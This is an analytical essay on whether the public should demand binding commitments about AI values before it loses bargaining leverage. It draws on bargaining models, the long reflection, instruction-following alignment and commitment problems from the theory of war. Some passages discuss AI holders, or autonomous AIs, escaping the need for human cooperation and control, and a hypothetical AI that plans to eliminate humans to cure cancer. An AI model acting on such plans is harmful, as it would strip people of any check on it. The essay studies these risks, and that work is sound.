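# When People Lose Their Leverage over Those Who Control Advanced AI, and Whether to Demand a Say in Its Values Before Then

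## What is being demanded, of whom, and why timing matters

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Whoever succeeds will have to decide what the system should serve. It could carry out the orders of the people who run it or act on its own judgment of what is good for humanity, with many possibilities in between. Researchers call the goal a developer aims to give a system its alignment target.

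Many people who work on this question want to give the first powerful AI systems a modest target and decide later what AI should finally serve. This plan, called deferral, is appealing because nobody has a worked-out answer to the larger question and a wrong answer could be very hard to undo. It also places a lot of trust in the AI holders, the few company leaders and governments that decide what the most capable systems do. Advocates are those outside that circle who press for a say in what AI should serve, such as a union, a church, or the government of a country with no AI industry. The dispute is about whether advocates can safely wait for the holders to consult them, or must win a promise while the holders still need something from them.

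### Deferral in three steps

Deferral begins with a minimal alignment target, a limited goal that leaves the larger value questions open. Examples are following instructions and carrying out a single, well-defined job. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a more ambitious target proposed by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A superintelligent system would do what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves fully, to the extent that most of them would then agree. The entry warns developers not to try this first, because they would have to get a strange and recursive goal right on the first attempt, in an autonomous system with an open-ended mission. If AGI is twenty years away or less, the entry recommends first building a "Task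 AGI" that performs some relatively simple act, enough to escape the immediate danger, and leaving the question of everyone's values for a second system.

Next, the operators use the first system to make the world safe. The main danger is other AI, because a careful developer gains little if a careless one builds something lethal a few months later. So the operators would try to stop or slow the dangerous projects, by treaty if possible and by monitoring or sabotage if not. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the condition they hope to reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security?*). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin.

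People settle what they value only then. Ord calls this period the Long Reflection, and in the lines that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes from his book, he describes humanity as having the time and freedom to consider which future it wants before committing to one. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry collects several estimates of how long this might take. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million. The argument for taking so long is that serious people have been badly wrong about morality before (Aristotle defended slavery), and people today are probably making mistakes of the same size. Ten thousand years of reflection would also be a short delay compared with a future that could last billions of years.

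Some writers use "deferring" in a different sense. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, it means that AIs would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Deferring the choice of an AI's values, by contrast, only postpones that choice and leaves open who will eventually make it. Thomas Cederborg, in an essay on which alignment target to aim at, groups together proposals in which an AI grows enormously more capable and then leaves the choice of final target to somebody else, such as a group of uploads (human minds running as software) or a political process that governments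 specified beforehand. An outsider has good reason to care who would make the choice, and whether anyone has specified this.

### Why the first systems may simply obey

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) predicted that developers will build the first AGIs to do what particular people tell them. His *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* distinguishes two meanings of alignment among researchers. Value alignment means that an AGI acts autonomously on values close enough to those of humans. What Herd calls personal intent alignment means that the AGI follows a designated person or group, its principals.

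Herd models the AI on a good employee. If she is told to raise sales of one product, she does not do it by wrecking sales of another, because her boss might not want that. Even when she is certain that her boss needs a vacation, she asks before clearing the calendar. An AI like this would work out what its principals mean, check before any large step, and stay open to new orders, including the order to stop.

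Herd's technical argument is that an instruction-following AI gives its operators a chance to correct mistakes. In *Intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment* (2024), he imagines a system that is told to cure cancer and concludes that eliminating humans would do it. If the system is not yet powerful enough to act at once, an operator can ask what the plan is and call it off. Developers who try to give AI human values directly have to be right the first time. An instruction-following system also doesn't require anyone to solve ethics, since it takes its ethics from whoever gives the orders. Herd adds that all this works much better if months or years separate near-human from superhuman AI, which he thought quite likely.

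Profit and the wish for control are also reasons to expect obedient AI. One reader of Herd's 2024 essay observed that ChatGPT's customers pay for something that helps them with their own projects, and that few would rent a system that spent its time on whatever was best for humanity. Herd agreed in a reply that the profit motive was a powerful reason. He wrote in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) that the people who will make the decision have an extra motive to believe in instruction-following, because it lets them keep power.

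This forecast comes from one researcher, Herd, who argues from incentives and engineering and has since revised it. By 2025 he thought developers were more likely to try instruction-following than he had previously thought, but less likely to find it easy. Developers currently train systems both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and Herd expects that mixture to last, with instructions as the dominant part. A commenter on the 2025 essay doubted that it could last, arguing that more capable systems will have more ways to harm third parties, and that only a system with the values needed to weigh consequences for others can cope. Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview with MacAskill outlines a middle course, in which AI has prosocial drives and helps people reflect without promoting a particular moral view. Either alternative would give outsiders some protection that plain obedience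 does not, though the people who control the AI would still choose its drives.

If Herd is broadly right, the long reflection that was supposed to include everyone begins only when the few principals order it. Herd acknowledges this problem and thinks the most likely outcome is that the technical side of alignment succeeds and the societal side fails. He regards human control of AGI as a temporary stage, since somebody malevolent would eventually get hold of it. He wants the obedient system to help work out value alignment, after which an AI with good values would take over from its human commanders. A commenter on the stepping-stone essay asked what use that solution would be if an AGI loyal to someone who didn't care about it had already taken permanent control. Herd answered that his plan does require limits on how many AGIs exist. He thought a handful under different people might be stable,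 and that a government enforcing such limits would almost have to share AI's benefits widely to make them acceptable. He also mentioned oversight boards. These are hopes about how the people who control AGI will behave, and none of them would compel someone who prefers otherwise.

### Three promises a company could make

Advocates who would rather not depend on hope can ask AI holders for a value-deliberation commitment, a binding promise to settle lasting value questions through a stated process that includes others instead of deciding alone. The promise needs to be binding because otherwise a board could drop it at its next meeting. The process needs to be stated in advance because holders who can write it after they see where the argument is heading can usually get the result they like.

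Advocates could also demand more than this, or less. A company might expect to control, within a year, a system well ahead of any rival's. Two years after that, its leaders might want the system to draw up and enforce permanent rules on who owns the resources of the solar system. The obstacles they face would depend on what they had promised.

They might have promised a particular value system, for example that their AI will uphold liberal democratic values. In that case the ownership rules may go ahead if they fit those values, and the company decides whether they fit unless the promise names another judge. Outsiders can read such a promise and compare it with what the company does. But its wording may need to change later. Arbital asks anyone who proposes liberal democratic values as the target whether they would want to adjust their definition a little after more discussion, and whether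 they would really want to be stuck with the off-the-cuff version a million years from now. Advocates with different values would also have to agree on a value system before they could ask the company for anything.

Or they might have promised a process for choosing values and left the outcome open, which is the value-deliberation commitment proper. The body named in the promise, perhaps a citizens' assembly or a treaty conference, would then decide the ownership rules, and the company would have to wait for its decision. Arbital explains the attraction with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise figure would please neither of them, but they could agree that the AI should reason from the evidence by rules they both accept. Such agreement is easier before anyone has seen the answer. So people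 can settle now what those who control a later system should do with it, and set up commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, to see that they still do it when the time comes.

Yudkowsky's own process is a computation the AI would perform on everyone's idealized wishes. Others want a political process instead. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* recommends democratically determined societal values as the target, on the grounds that they have broad support. Cederborg imagines a coalition of powerful governments insisting on a political process designed to preserve the current balance of power. Such a process would suit those governments better than it would suit anyone else. A badly designed process can do as much harm as a badly chosen list of values.

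Finally, the company's leaders might have promised only to do nothing irreversible, which would rule out permanent ownership rules but allow temporary ones. This asks the least, since nobody has to agree about values or about who sits in an assembly, and it matches the spirit of a long reflection. But it is hard to say what counts as irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson, in an article that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts, points out that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. EA Forum's entry records a related criticism that driving existential risk down to almost nothing will itself require large irreversible decisions about global governance,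 space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which the reflection was meant to consider. On that view, the company could not strictly keep its promise and also make the world safe.

A workable version of the promise would probably name the forbidden acts, such as launching an autonomous AI whose goals nobody can change. Even then, the promise would only delay the decision. It would not settle who decides when the waiting is over, so the holders could keep the promise for thirty years and then decide alone.

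### The objection from lost leverage

Each of these promises limits the company's freedom, so its leaders need a reason to make it and another to keep it. At present they depend on many people. Engineers can quit, customers and investors can go elsewhere, and legislators can pass laws. A government that controlled such a system would likewise depend on its taxpayers, and on police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Leverage, which bargaining theory defines precisely, is the ability to make whoever controls the system better off by cooperating, or worse off by refusing or resisting.

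Suppose that AI does the engineering, earns the revenue and guards the buildings. The critics of deferral ask why the holders would then open a fair deliberation about what AI should serve, when their own preferences might lose. Holders who no longer need anyone else have no reason to deliberate fairly, apart from whatever goodwill they have. If that is correct, advocates have to obtain the commitment earlier, while their cooperation is still worth something to the holders.

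The objection applies even if leaders sincerely intend to consult everyone later, because by then they could find that they prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. But it assumes that those who control advanced AI will stop needing other people, and that conscience, habit and rivalry with one another will not restrain them as other people's leverage once did. Either assumption could be false. Securing a promise early also carries a risk, because the people making it will understand the question less well than they would later.

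*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* makes a separate argument for haste. It calls for research into which targets would be dangerous if a developer actually hit them, and argues that there might not be time for this research later. It disagrees with people who think every realistic future either contains misaligned AI, which would make the choice of target irrelevant, or leaves plenty of time for the research afterwards. Lost leverage is a different concern, because the time to bargain could run out even if centuries remained for thinking.

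Nobody knows when people will lose their leverage, but three things would affect the timing. Takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, determines how much warning advocates get. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the possibility of a very rapid rise in capabilities soon after human-level AI. The pace of automation determines whether workers lose their bargaining power gradually or nearly all at once. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an open disagreement between people who expect businesses to adopt AI almost seamlessly and people who expect brittle systems and slow organizational change to hold it back. Automated enforcement, meaning surveillance, policing or military force that works without the consent of many human participants, would let those who control advanced AI impose decisions that the people once needed to carry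 them out would have refused.

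## What leverage is and when it runs out

Bargaining theory gives leverage a precise meaning. It predicts how two parties who can both gain from an agreement will divide the gain, which depends on the disagreement point, what each side ends up with if they fail to agree. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash assumed that two people bargain equally well, know each other's tastes exactly, and never settle for a deal when another would suit both of them better. He also assumed that removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice. Only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, a trade worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. When the two can also pay each other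 in money, both end up with the same profit.

Suppose a mine earns 100 a year when its owner and the miners cooperate. If they fail to agree, the owner could earn 20 with a few outsiders and the miners could earn 30 on their farms. Cooperation earns 50 more than the two fallbacks combined. If they split that gain equally, the owner gets 45 and the miners get 55. Then the owner buys machines that would earn 60 without any miners. Cooperation now adds only 10, so the miners' pay drops to 35. The miners work as hard and the mine earns as much as before, but they are paid less because the owner needs them less.

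Thirty-five is still more than the miners earned on their farms. In Nash's 1950 setting they could never do worse than the farms, because he assumed that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. If the owner can divert the farms' water, the miners' fallback falls from 30 to, say, 10. Each side now gets its fallback plus 15, so the miners accept 25. That is less than they earned before the mine opened, yet both sides prefer the deal to a breakdown, and the owner never has to divert the water. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that in this version each player chooses a threat for its effect on the eventual deal. A player can then end up worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, where each does what is best for itself given what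 the other does.

Bargaining therefore guarantees people only their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. Their former standard of living doesn't matter unless they could go back to it. The miners' leverage is what the owner would lose if talks broke down, which is the 40 that the machines could not earn on their own, plus any damage from a strike or lawsuit.

### A model of losing leverage

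In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses this theory to ask whether AI's need for people will be enough to keep them better off than they were before AI. His two parties are the human population and the AI population, but he adds that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it. That case concerns advocates most, so below, the stronger party is the AI holder and the weaker party is everyone else.

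The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Everyone else gets a share x and the holder keeps the rest. The outcome depends mainly on these quantities:

- x_h is the share that everyone else needs in order to live as well as they did before AI. They had the whole unit then, but AI makes resources more productive in their hands too. In the form Mohseni uses for his computations, a fivefold rise in productivity means they need a fifth as much, so x_h is 0.2.
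- θ (theta) is the holder's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce if everyone else stopped cooperating.
- γ (gamma) is the cost of conflict to the holder, the output it would lose to strikes, sabotage, confiscation or war, again as a fraction of full output.
- α (alpha) is how much the holder cares about everyone else, from 0 for no care to 1 for caring about nothing else.

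Take a holder with no care at all. If it reaches an agreement that gives others the share x, production runs at full strength and it keeps 1 − x. If talks fail, it produces θ alone and loses γ in the conflict, which leaves θ − γ. So it prefers the agreement only if 1 − x is larger than θ − γ, or equivalently if x is smaller than 1 − θ + γ. Everyone else is better off than before AI only if x is larger than x_h. Both can be true at once only if

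x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The sum on the right is the most an uncaring holder would pay. It consists of what the holder gains from cooperation, 1 − θ, and what it saves by avoiding a fight, γ. (The share must also be large enough to keep workers and institutions functioning, since otherwise cooperation brings the holder nothing extra.)

Suppose AI has made people's resources five times as productive, so that they need only 0.20 to keep their old standard of living. If θ is 0.85 and γ is 0.10, a breakdown in talks would leave the holder 0.75, so it would hand over up to 0.25, which is enough. If θ rises to 0.95 and γ falls to 0.05, a breakdown would leave it 0.90, so it would refuse to hand over more than 0.10. People might then get 0.10, half of what they need.

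Even in the better case, people depend partly on their ability to cause trouble to get what they need. Their cooperation alone is worth 0.15 to the holder, less than the 0.20 they need, and the holder would have 0.85 if it had nobody to deal with. Mohseni does not count such a relationship as mutually beneficial. A holder in that position has a good reason to spend money on making resistance less damaging to it, for example by building spare data centres in another country.

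The holder's capability does not appear in the condition. If a holder becomes a thousand times more productive, its gains from an agreement and from going it alone grow in the same proportion, so its willingness to share stays the same if θ and γ do. The claim that leverage runs out also assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI improves. Mohseni states that he assumes this and does not prove it. θ would reach 1 if AI could do all human work and robots could build and maintain the supply chain for computing, but it need not if new tasks for people keep appearing.

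γ might fall because a penalty of fixed size destroys a smaller share of a larger company's output. A strike that costs $10 billion destroys half the output of a company that produces $20 billion, but only half a percent of the output of one that produces $2 trillion. Other penalties grow with their target. A court that can confiscate a company takes all of it, however large it has become, and a state can jail a billionaire as easily as a shopkeeper if its officers obey. For human holders, γ could therefore stay high for a long time, provided that the people who enforce the law remain willing and able to act against them. In this respect the model fits human holders less neatly than autonomous AI, and the difference favors everyone else. The paper does not estimate θ or γ for any real company, so it identifies what to measure but not when leverage would run out.

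### Why the benefit can end before the dependence does

A holder that would give up 0.25 if it had to will try to give up less. Mohseni represents its ability to do so as bargaining power, p, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. As p approaches its maximum of 1, everyone else gets either what they would have if the talks failed or the bare minimum that keeps them working, whichever is better for them.

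This can happen even when the holder depends on people completely. Suppose productivity is still fivefold, θ and γ are 0, and a share of 0.05 is enough to keep people working. Suppose also that a breakdown would cost them half their former standard of living, because the holder controls much of the land and energy they would have to live on. The holder would produce nothing without them, but the formula gives them only about 0.076, which leaves them at half their old standard. They accept because refusing would get them no more, since they would go hungry before the holder did even if they brought its income to zero.

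The paper traces an imaginary transition in which the stronger side's independence and bargaining power rise together. Throughout it, people need a third of all resources to keep their old standard of living. The stronger side depends on people enough to give them that much until it can produce two thirds of its output alone, which happens at 0.63 on a scale from 0 at the start of the transition to 1 at the end. But its growing bargaining power pushes people's share below a third much earlier, at 0.27, when it can produce only about a third of its output alone.

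Mohseni chose the path, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.63 is an illustration, not a forecast. He also tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62 percent of them, some deal would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining produced such a deal without any care in only 37 percent. As he points out, these percentages also depend on the ranges he chose, but they show that the difference is not a quirk of one path. Someone who tracked only how much AI companies still need workers would be using the wrong measure, or would at least need a second one.

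### Only those who cannot be undercut keep leverage

The analysis so far treats everyone else as a single bargaining party, which overstates their leverage, because the holder can deal with people separately. Suppose it needs a crew to maintain its power supply, and several equally good crews are available. Any crew that asks for more than its fallback loses the job to another that asks for slightly less, until the price reaches the fallback. This happens even if the work is vital. Mohseni proves this for two or more identical suppliers, and concludes that dependence protects people only if the holder depends on someone it cannot replace.

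Suppliers can gain leverage by forming a coalition, as unions traditionally have. Otherwise leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, such as a scarce type of chip. In a computed example, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the stronger side doesn't care about the elite at all, the elite stays above its former standard of living until the stronger side can produce 92 percent of its output alone. To do the same, the other 95 percent of the population need the stronger side to care about them a great deal (α of 0.81) when it can produce only 50 percent of its output alone, and even more (α of 0.96) when it can produce 90 percent.

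Much of that gap comes from also assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no care at 50 percent independence. But the assumption about bargaining power has some support within the model, since one reason the majority has less is that its members can replace one another.

A government that hosts the only maker of some essential machine could therefore press demands long after a union of ordinary office workers no longer could. A church has even less to withhold. The union and the church would need allies at a chokepoint, and those allies' interests might differ from theirs. The paper makes the same point about proposals to control AI through chips and data centres, which would preserve leverage for the controllers but leave everyone else dependent on how the controllers treat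 them.

Competition between holders helps people up to a point. If two AI companies need the same people, they will keep raising their offers until the winner gains nothing by winning. People then get the full value of their cooperation, 1 − θ. Competition cannot get them more than that, so when θ is 0.95, they get at most 0.05. Companies that expect to bid against each other also have a reason to agree beforehand not to.

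### Each demand has its own deadline

The condition x_h < 1 − θ + γ covers only one demand, the old standard of living. Mohseni's reasoning can be extended to any other demand, though his paper does not take this step, by replacing x_h with the fraction of output, or of whatever else the holder hopes to achieve, that it would give up by agreeing. An uncaring holder will consider the demand only while that fraction is below 1 − θ + γ. The holder in the second case above, which would give up at most 0.10, turns down a demand that requires giving up 0.20 but can still accept one that requires 0.05.

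| Independence θ | Cost of conflict γ | Most the holder would pay | Demand costing 0.20 | Demand costing 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 | possible | possible |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | refused | possible |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | refused | refused |

People lose the leverage to obtain different commitments at different times. The window for a commitment is the period in which advocates have enough leverage to obtain it. It closes when the most the holder would concede falls to what the commitment requires, so a commitment that requires a small concession stays obtainable for longer than one that requires a large concession.

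If a holder makes a value-deliberation commitment, it might expect a citizens' assembly to overrule it with a probability of one in five, on matters worth a quarter of everything it hopes to achieve. Its expected loss is then 5% of that total. If it thinks the assembly will certainly overrule it on the same matters, the expected loss is 25%. People need more leverage to win a commitment when the holder expects to lose more by it, so the details of the process affect how late they can demand it as well as the result. They therefore have reason to ask early for a body whose views are far from the holder's. A promise to do nothing irreversible only postpones the holder's plans, so the holder might lose less by making it, but delay could be very damaging to a company that is racing a rival.

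How much a company gives up by promising a shared process also changes over time. A company that doesn't know whether it or a competitor will end up in control gives up less, because the promise may never bind it, and it gains if its competitors make the same promise. Once it is confident of winning, it is giving away something it expects to own. If that is right, the commitment requires the company to give up more over time, while the most it would agree to give up shrinks, so the chance to get the commitment ends sooner than the table suggests.

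Different demands also draw on the same leverage. In the second row of the table, the holder would give up 0.10 in total. If it already gives up 0.08 to keep workers on the job, only 0.02 is left, and the demand that requires 0.05 fails. Unions bargaining for wages may therefore compete with advocates bargaining for a say in AI's values. The table shows what a holder could accept, not what it will accept. A holder with strong bargaining power can refuse much smaller demands if the people making them would be no better off after negotiations broke down.

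### Would people still be worth something to the holder?

The most popular reason for thinking that θ will stay below 1 is comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but he still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) first gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

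In Smith's example, some amount of computing power can create $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor creates $200 in that hour. The AI is five times better than the doctor, but using it to see the patient means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. Smith thinks this holds even as computing gets cheaper, because a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI.

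The argument holds only if something limits AI that doesn't also limit people. Smith's candidate is computing power, which human brains don't use. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that many readers had mistaken a possibility for a guarantee, and that the post could be read as a case for legal limits on data centres. The argument's weak point is energy and land, because people need them too. If anyone can turn energy directly into more computing power, AI's owners may outbid people for fuel and food. Horses lost out in a similar way when motor vehicles arrived and people found better uses for the land and labor that went into keeping them. Smith doubts that energy will be the only constraint, because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons specific to chips, and he expects governments to step in before people starve.

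Critics have mostly disputed the claim that people who remain useful will be well paid. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly notes that no law of economics keeps the pay for human work above subsistence. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail in conditions so different from those it was built for.

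Mohseni's answer is more useful here because it concerns leverage. Comparative advantage means that people add something, so θ is below 1. But this protects them only if they add more than they need and can hold out for it. In Smith's example, the economy produces $2,200 when the doctor and the computing power are both at work and $2,000 if the doctor stops, so θ is about 0.91 and cooperation is worth about 0.09. That would not cover a need of 0.20. It would if AI had made people's resources more than 11 times as productive and the doctor had no colleague willing to work for less.

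Smith could also be right that comparative advantage will protect wages, and people could still lose their leverage. He imagines an economy that produces $10 million a year per person, in which the rich pay $300 for a haircut without thinking about it. Barbers would live well, but their customers could do without haircuts, or get them from a machine, with hardly any loss. Barbers therefore couldn't win a promise about what AI should serve by going on strike.

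### Would a rich or contented holder pay anyway?

Supporting people also takes fewer resources in a richer economy. If AI makes resources 1,000 times as productive, people need a thousandth of them to live as they do now. Mohseni agrees, but replies that a holder still needs a reason to give up even that much. When θ is 1 and γ is 0, an uncaring holder loses a little output on every unit it leaves to others, so it leaves them nothing. This is correct, but the case is extreme. If people need only 0.001, a cost of conflict of 0.002 is enough to make the holder better off providing it, and a modest risk of riots would create a cost that large. Mohseni also doubts that the need can fall so far, since people will still need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point.

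The best reason to expect living standards to outlast other things people might bargain for is probably that growth will make people cheap to support. Taxes and transfers could pay for that support. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without redistribution a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, will probably capture the gains from faster growth. Whether governments redistribute depends on whether they still need their citizens. Mohseni's paper cites M. L. Ross's 2001 work on oil and democracy, which found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Growth doesn't make it similarly easy to give people a say in what AI should serve. If anything, it becomes harder, because the decision matters more when AI can do more.

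The holder might also eventually have enough wealth to have little reason to harm people. Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as people matter less to the economy, harming them becomes easier but also less worthwhile. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who hold no power and obstruct nobody. Barnett is writing about independent AIs that could own property and make contracts, but his argument also applies to a human holder with an enormous fortune. He answers the worry that people might fare more like wild animals, which die when somebody clears a forest, by arguing that people can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. He also suggests that AIs may protect weaker agents because they could one day be weaker themselves. He expects people to be better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement, even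 if AIs extorted money from them.

A commenter on the essay objected that the terms of such a settlement would keep getting worse. Each year the AIs would lose less from a fight and people would have less to offer, until the "negotiated solution" was a painless death in exchange for not resisting. This is an extreme case of the falling disagreement point described earlier. Mohseni concedes part of Barnett's case, agreeing that if the stronger side can get everything it wants without taking what people have, people keep their old standard of living even if negotiations break down. But the stronger side could still leave people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

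How much the holder must care about others depends heavily on whether its goals have a limit. Once θ is 1 and γ is 0, people rely entirely on α, the holder's care. To bring others back to their old standard of living, which is worth about 0.63 on the paper's scale, the holder has to give up κ·x_h, where κ is its output per unit of resources. This requires α to be at least κ·x_h / (κ·x_h + 0.63). With x_h at 0.2, that is 0.24 when κ is 1 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required α approaches 1 as κ grows unless the holder's goals have a limit, in which case it stops rising. Among the simulated cases where the stronger side was highly independent, held most of the bargaining power and could inflict heavy losses, the median required α was 0.98 with unlimited goals and 0.51 when the value of the stronger side's output did not grow with capability.

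A person is more likely to have limited wants than a machine set to maximize something, since a person can live in only so many houses. But those who control advanced AI may want to outdo a rival, spread a religion or shape the far future, and such aims can use up any amount of resources.

Even a holder with limited goals might refuse to share control. In an extension of the model, people value being able to correct the holder as well as consumption, and no amount of consumption makes up for losing that ability entirely. When the holder has nearly all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before only if α, how much the holder cares about them, is at least ρg / (ρg + c). Here ρ is how effectively people's control leads to a correction, g is how much the holder values what it is doing, and c is the weight people put on control. The threshold doesn't rise with capability, but it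 does rise with ρ, so the better the correction works, the more the holder must care about people to accept it. A value-deliberation commitment is a demand for this kind of control. If the process has real power to overrule the holder, a moderately kind holder may refuse it, even one who would happily pay for everyone's retirement.

### Holders who care

Human holders have families, friends and consciences, so α is unlikely to be zero. A holder who cares moderately about others and whose own wants are limited might keep everyone comfortable even if no one else had any leverage. This is probably the most likely way for the pessimistic argument about living standards to fail.

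It is less reassuring for advocates, because a holder can care about people without letting them decide. They can sincerely want everyone to be healthy, safe and rich, and arrange all of it, while trusting nobody else's judgment about what AI should serve. A result from Mohseni captures part of this. If the stronger side cares about a measurable stand-in for people's welfare, such as their income, its effective care is lower than it appears. With α at 0.9 and a half-faithful stand-in, the effective figure is about 0.82, which may be too low when the threshold is high.

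The number of holders also matters. When several of them care about the public, each benefits from what the others give and would rather leave the giving to them, as donors to a charity sometimes do. The least caring holder keeps the most and, if wealth grows in proportion to what each holder keeps, gains a growing share of the total. Under that assumption, one holder with substantial resources and too little care is eventually enough to reduce the public to their old standard of living or below it, however generous the others are. Equally caring holders can avoid this by giving the same fraction of what they have. A tax on all holders could also prevent it, if someone can still collect it.

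## Why promises may not outlast the leverage that won them

A tax on AI holders, or a promise from them, works only while someone can enforce it. Suppose advocates get a company to agree that a citizens' assembly will decide what its AI should ultimately serve, but the assembly will not meet for years. By then the company may no longer need the people who won the promise, and it will decide again whether to honor it. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Since everyone can foresee this, the promise is worth less than it appears even on the day the company makes it.

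### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

The idea comes from the study of war. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so a settlement that reflects their strength should suit both of them better. The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why sensible leaders fight anyway. Sometimes they misjudge each other, but he shows that they can also fight when they agree exactly on who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims. A coming shift in power can be enough if nobody above them can enforce an agreement.

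Suppose an AI holder and everyone else divide 100 units a year for two years. If talks break down, they fight with strikes, confiscation or force. The fight destroys a tenth of the total in that year and any later year, and the winner takes the rest. In the first year, everyone else would have an 80% chance of winning. By the second, the holder's AI will have improved enough to cut that chance to 20%.

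| | Everyone else expects | The holder expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fight this year, with 180 left to win | 144 | 36 |
| Fight next year, with 90 left to win | 18 | 72 |
| Peace, with a 75–25 split in both years | 150 | 50 |

Both sides prefer the 75–25 split to fighting this year. But next year the holder could get 72 by fighting, so it will not settle for 25, and everyone else can count on at most 28. Even if the holder gave them the whole 100 this year, their total would be 128, less than the 144 they can expect from fighting now. So they fight, and both sides do worse than they would have under the 75–25 split.

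*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this outcome. Fighting follows when one side's fallback grows, in a single step, by more than the two sides together would save by keeping the peace. In the example, the holder's fallback grows by 36, from 36 to 72, and peace saves 20. With a slower shift, in which everyone else's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the holder's fallback would grow by 9 and peace would be possible. The holder would have to hand over almost all of this year's 100, and everyone else would accept 45 next year.

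Fearon's own version runs over an unlimited number of periods. The rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ and stays there, δ is the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one, and c is what the declining state would lose by fighting. It attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The right-hand side shrinks quickly as δ approaches 1. For people who care about the future nearly as much as the present, a permanent loss of power outweighs a harm they suffer once. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is German leaders in 1914, who risked a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength.

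The problem can end without a fight, and for most advocates a fight is probably not the most likely outcome. Suppose a breakdown destroyed 40 percent of everything. Everyone else would get only 96 over the two years by fighting now, and only 12 by fighting next year. The holder could avoid a fight by paying them 84 this year and 12 next year. The weaker side would then accept one large payment followed by very little.

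That solution works for money because the holder can pay in advance. It does not work for a say in what AI should serve, because that decision is made in the second year, when the holder is strong. A company can give its workers shares today, but to give them a say in a decision it will make in ten years, it must hand over some power that they will still hold then. This makes a promise of a say in AI's values harder to secure than a wage agreement of equal value.

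Powell also discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength, so each concession strengthens the other state's next demand. If each concession shifts the balance only a little, the weaker state never fights, because conceding again is always as good for it as fighting. A patient state fights only when power would shift suddenly, for example through the loss of a mountain pass. If people cede control to AI holders in small steps, there may likewise be no step at which refusing seems worth the trouble.

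Fearon's theory of war applies more closely to governments than to companies, because states have no court above them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory directly to governments, arguing that their inability to make credible agreements creates a significant risk of war before one state develops AI far beyond human ability. A company that breaks a contract this year will lose in court, whatever its plans for AI. The commitment problem becomes serious if a company becomes too powerful for the courts to control, captures them, or persuades a legislature to change the law. Powell counts such legal changes among the sources of the problem, since one Congress cannot bind another.

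### Why ask for a vote when money is on offer?

If payments stop when the threat stops, people with temporary power should ask for something that still works afterwards. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this idea to explain why the rich men who controlled Europe's parliaments in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. They argue that the rich did it to prevent revolution, and that a promise of money would not have been enough.

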